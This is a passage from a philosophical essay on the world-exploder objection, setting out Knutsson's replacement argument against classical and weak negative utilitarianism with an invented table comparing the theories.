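J. J. C. Smart is right that moral horror isn't like a thermometer reading, since we can't check it with a second instrument and people have felt horror at plenty of harmless things. But an attraction to an abstract principle isn't like a reading either. Someone thinking about famine and torture might agree that only suffering matters, and only later notice that he has agreed to the painless killing of a contented hermit. Now that he knows more about what he agreed to, he can reasonably withdraw his agreement without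 claiming to have falsified anything.

### Replacing everyone

J. J. C. Smart thought in 1989 that a classical utilitarian could be a benevolent world-exploder only if he were a pessimist like Schopenhauer, who believed that life contains more misery than happiness. Knutsson replies that the utilitarian need not be nearly so pessimistic. Even if everyone alive today were happy, killing them all now would give a better total on the classical view if later generations were going to be miserable enough.

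Knutsson also describes cases that don't depend on pessimism. In one, Suboptimal Earth, someone can kill everybody and replace them with new beings, such as genetically modified animals or sentient machines, whose total well-being will be slightly greater. Classical utilitarianism implies that this would be right. Dale Jamieson described a similar "Replacement Argument" in 1984, but Knutsson remarks that philosophers have barely mentioned it since, though they have continued to cite R. N. Smart's objection.

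Some invented figures show how the theories come apart:

| | Leave people alone | Kill and replace them |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 300 | 500 |
| Suffering | 100 | 250 |
| Happiness minus suffering | 200 | 250 |
| Happiness minus twice the suffering | 100 | 0 |

In this case, a classical utilitarian should kill everyone, but a strong negative utilitarian should not, because the killing would lead to more suffering. A weak negative utilitarian should not kill them either if they give suffering more than one and a third times the weight of happiness.

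Giving suffering extra weight doesn't always protect people from being killed, though. In Knutsson's Suboptimal Paradise, no one suffers, but someone could painlessly kill everyone and replace them with beings who have slightly more well-being in total. If the new beings won't suffer either, a weak negative utilitarian has no suffering to give extra weight to, so he must kill everyone, just as a classical utilitarian must. Strong negative utilitarianism would permit the killing but not require it, since neither option contains suffering. Giving up the strong doctrine would therefore not have saved Acton or Watkins from this kind of objection if they had wanted to maximise a weighted total.

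Knutsson argues that killing to prevent something worse is generally less objectionable than killing to bring about something better. We put down injured animals to end their pain, and we accept that a police officer may shoot someone who is about to commit murder. I don't find these comparisons very reassuring, because the animal is in pain and the would-be murderer is a threat, but most of the people the world-exploder kills are neither in agony nor attacking anyone.

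A classical utilitarian might answer that nobody will ever be able to replace humanity. Knutsson thinks replacing humanity is about as likely to become the best option by classical utilitarian standards as killing everyone without replacement is by negative utilitarian standards. He considers artificial intelligence one of the more feasible causes of human extinction, and it might then create vast numbers of sentient beings.

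His conclusion applies only to people choosing between theories of this general kind. Someone who believes that it is wrong to kill innocent people whatever the total can raise the objection against all of them. But R. N. Smart had suggested that a utilitarian could explain the ruler's wickedness by the happiness in the lives he destroyed. If the ruler replaces his victims with even happier beings, that explanation fails, and killing them seems no less wicked.
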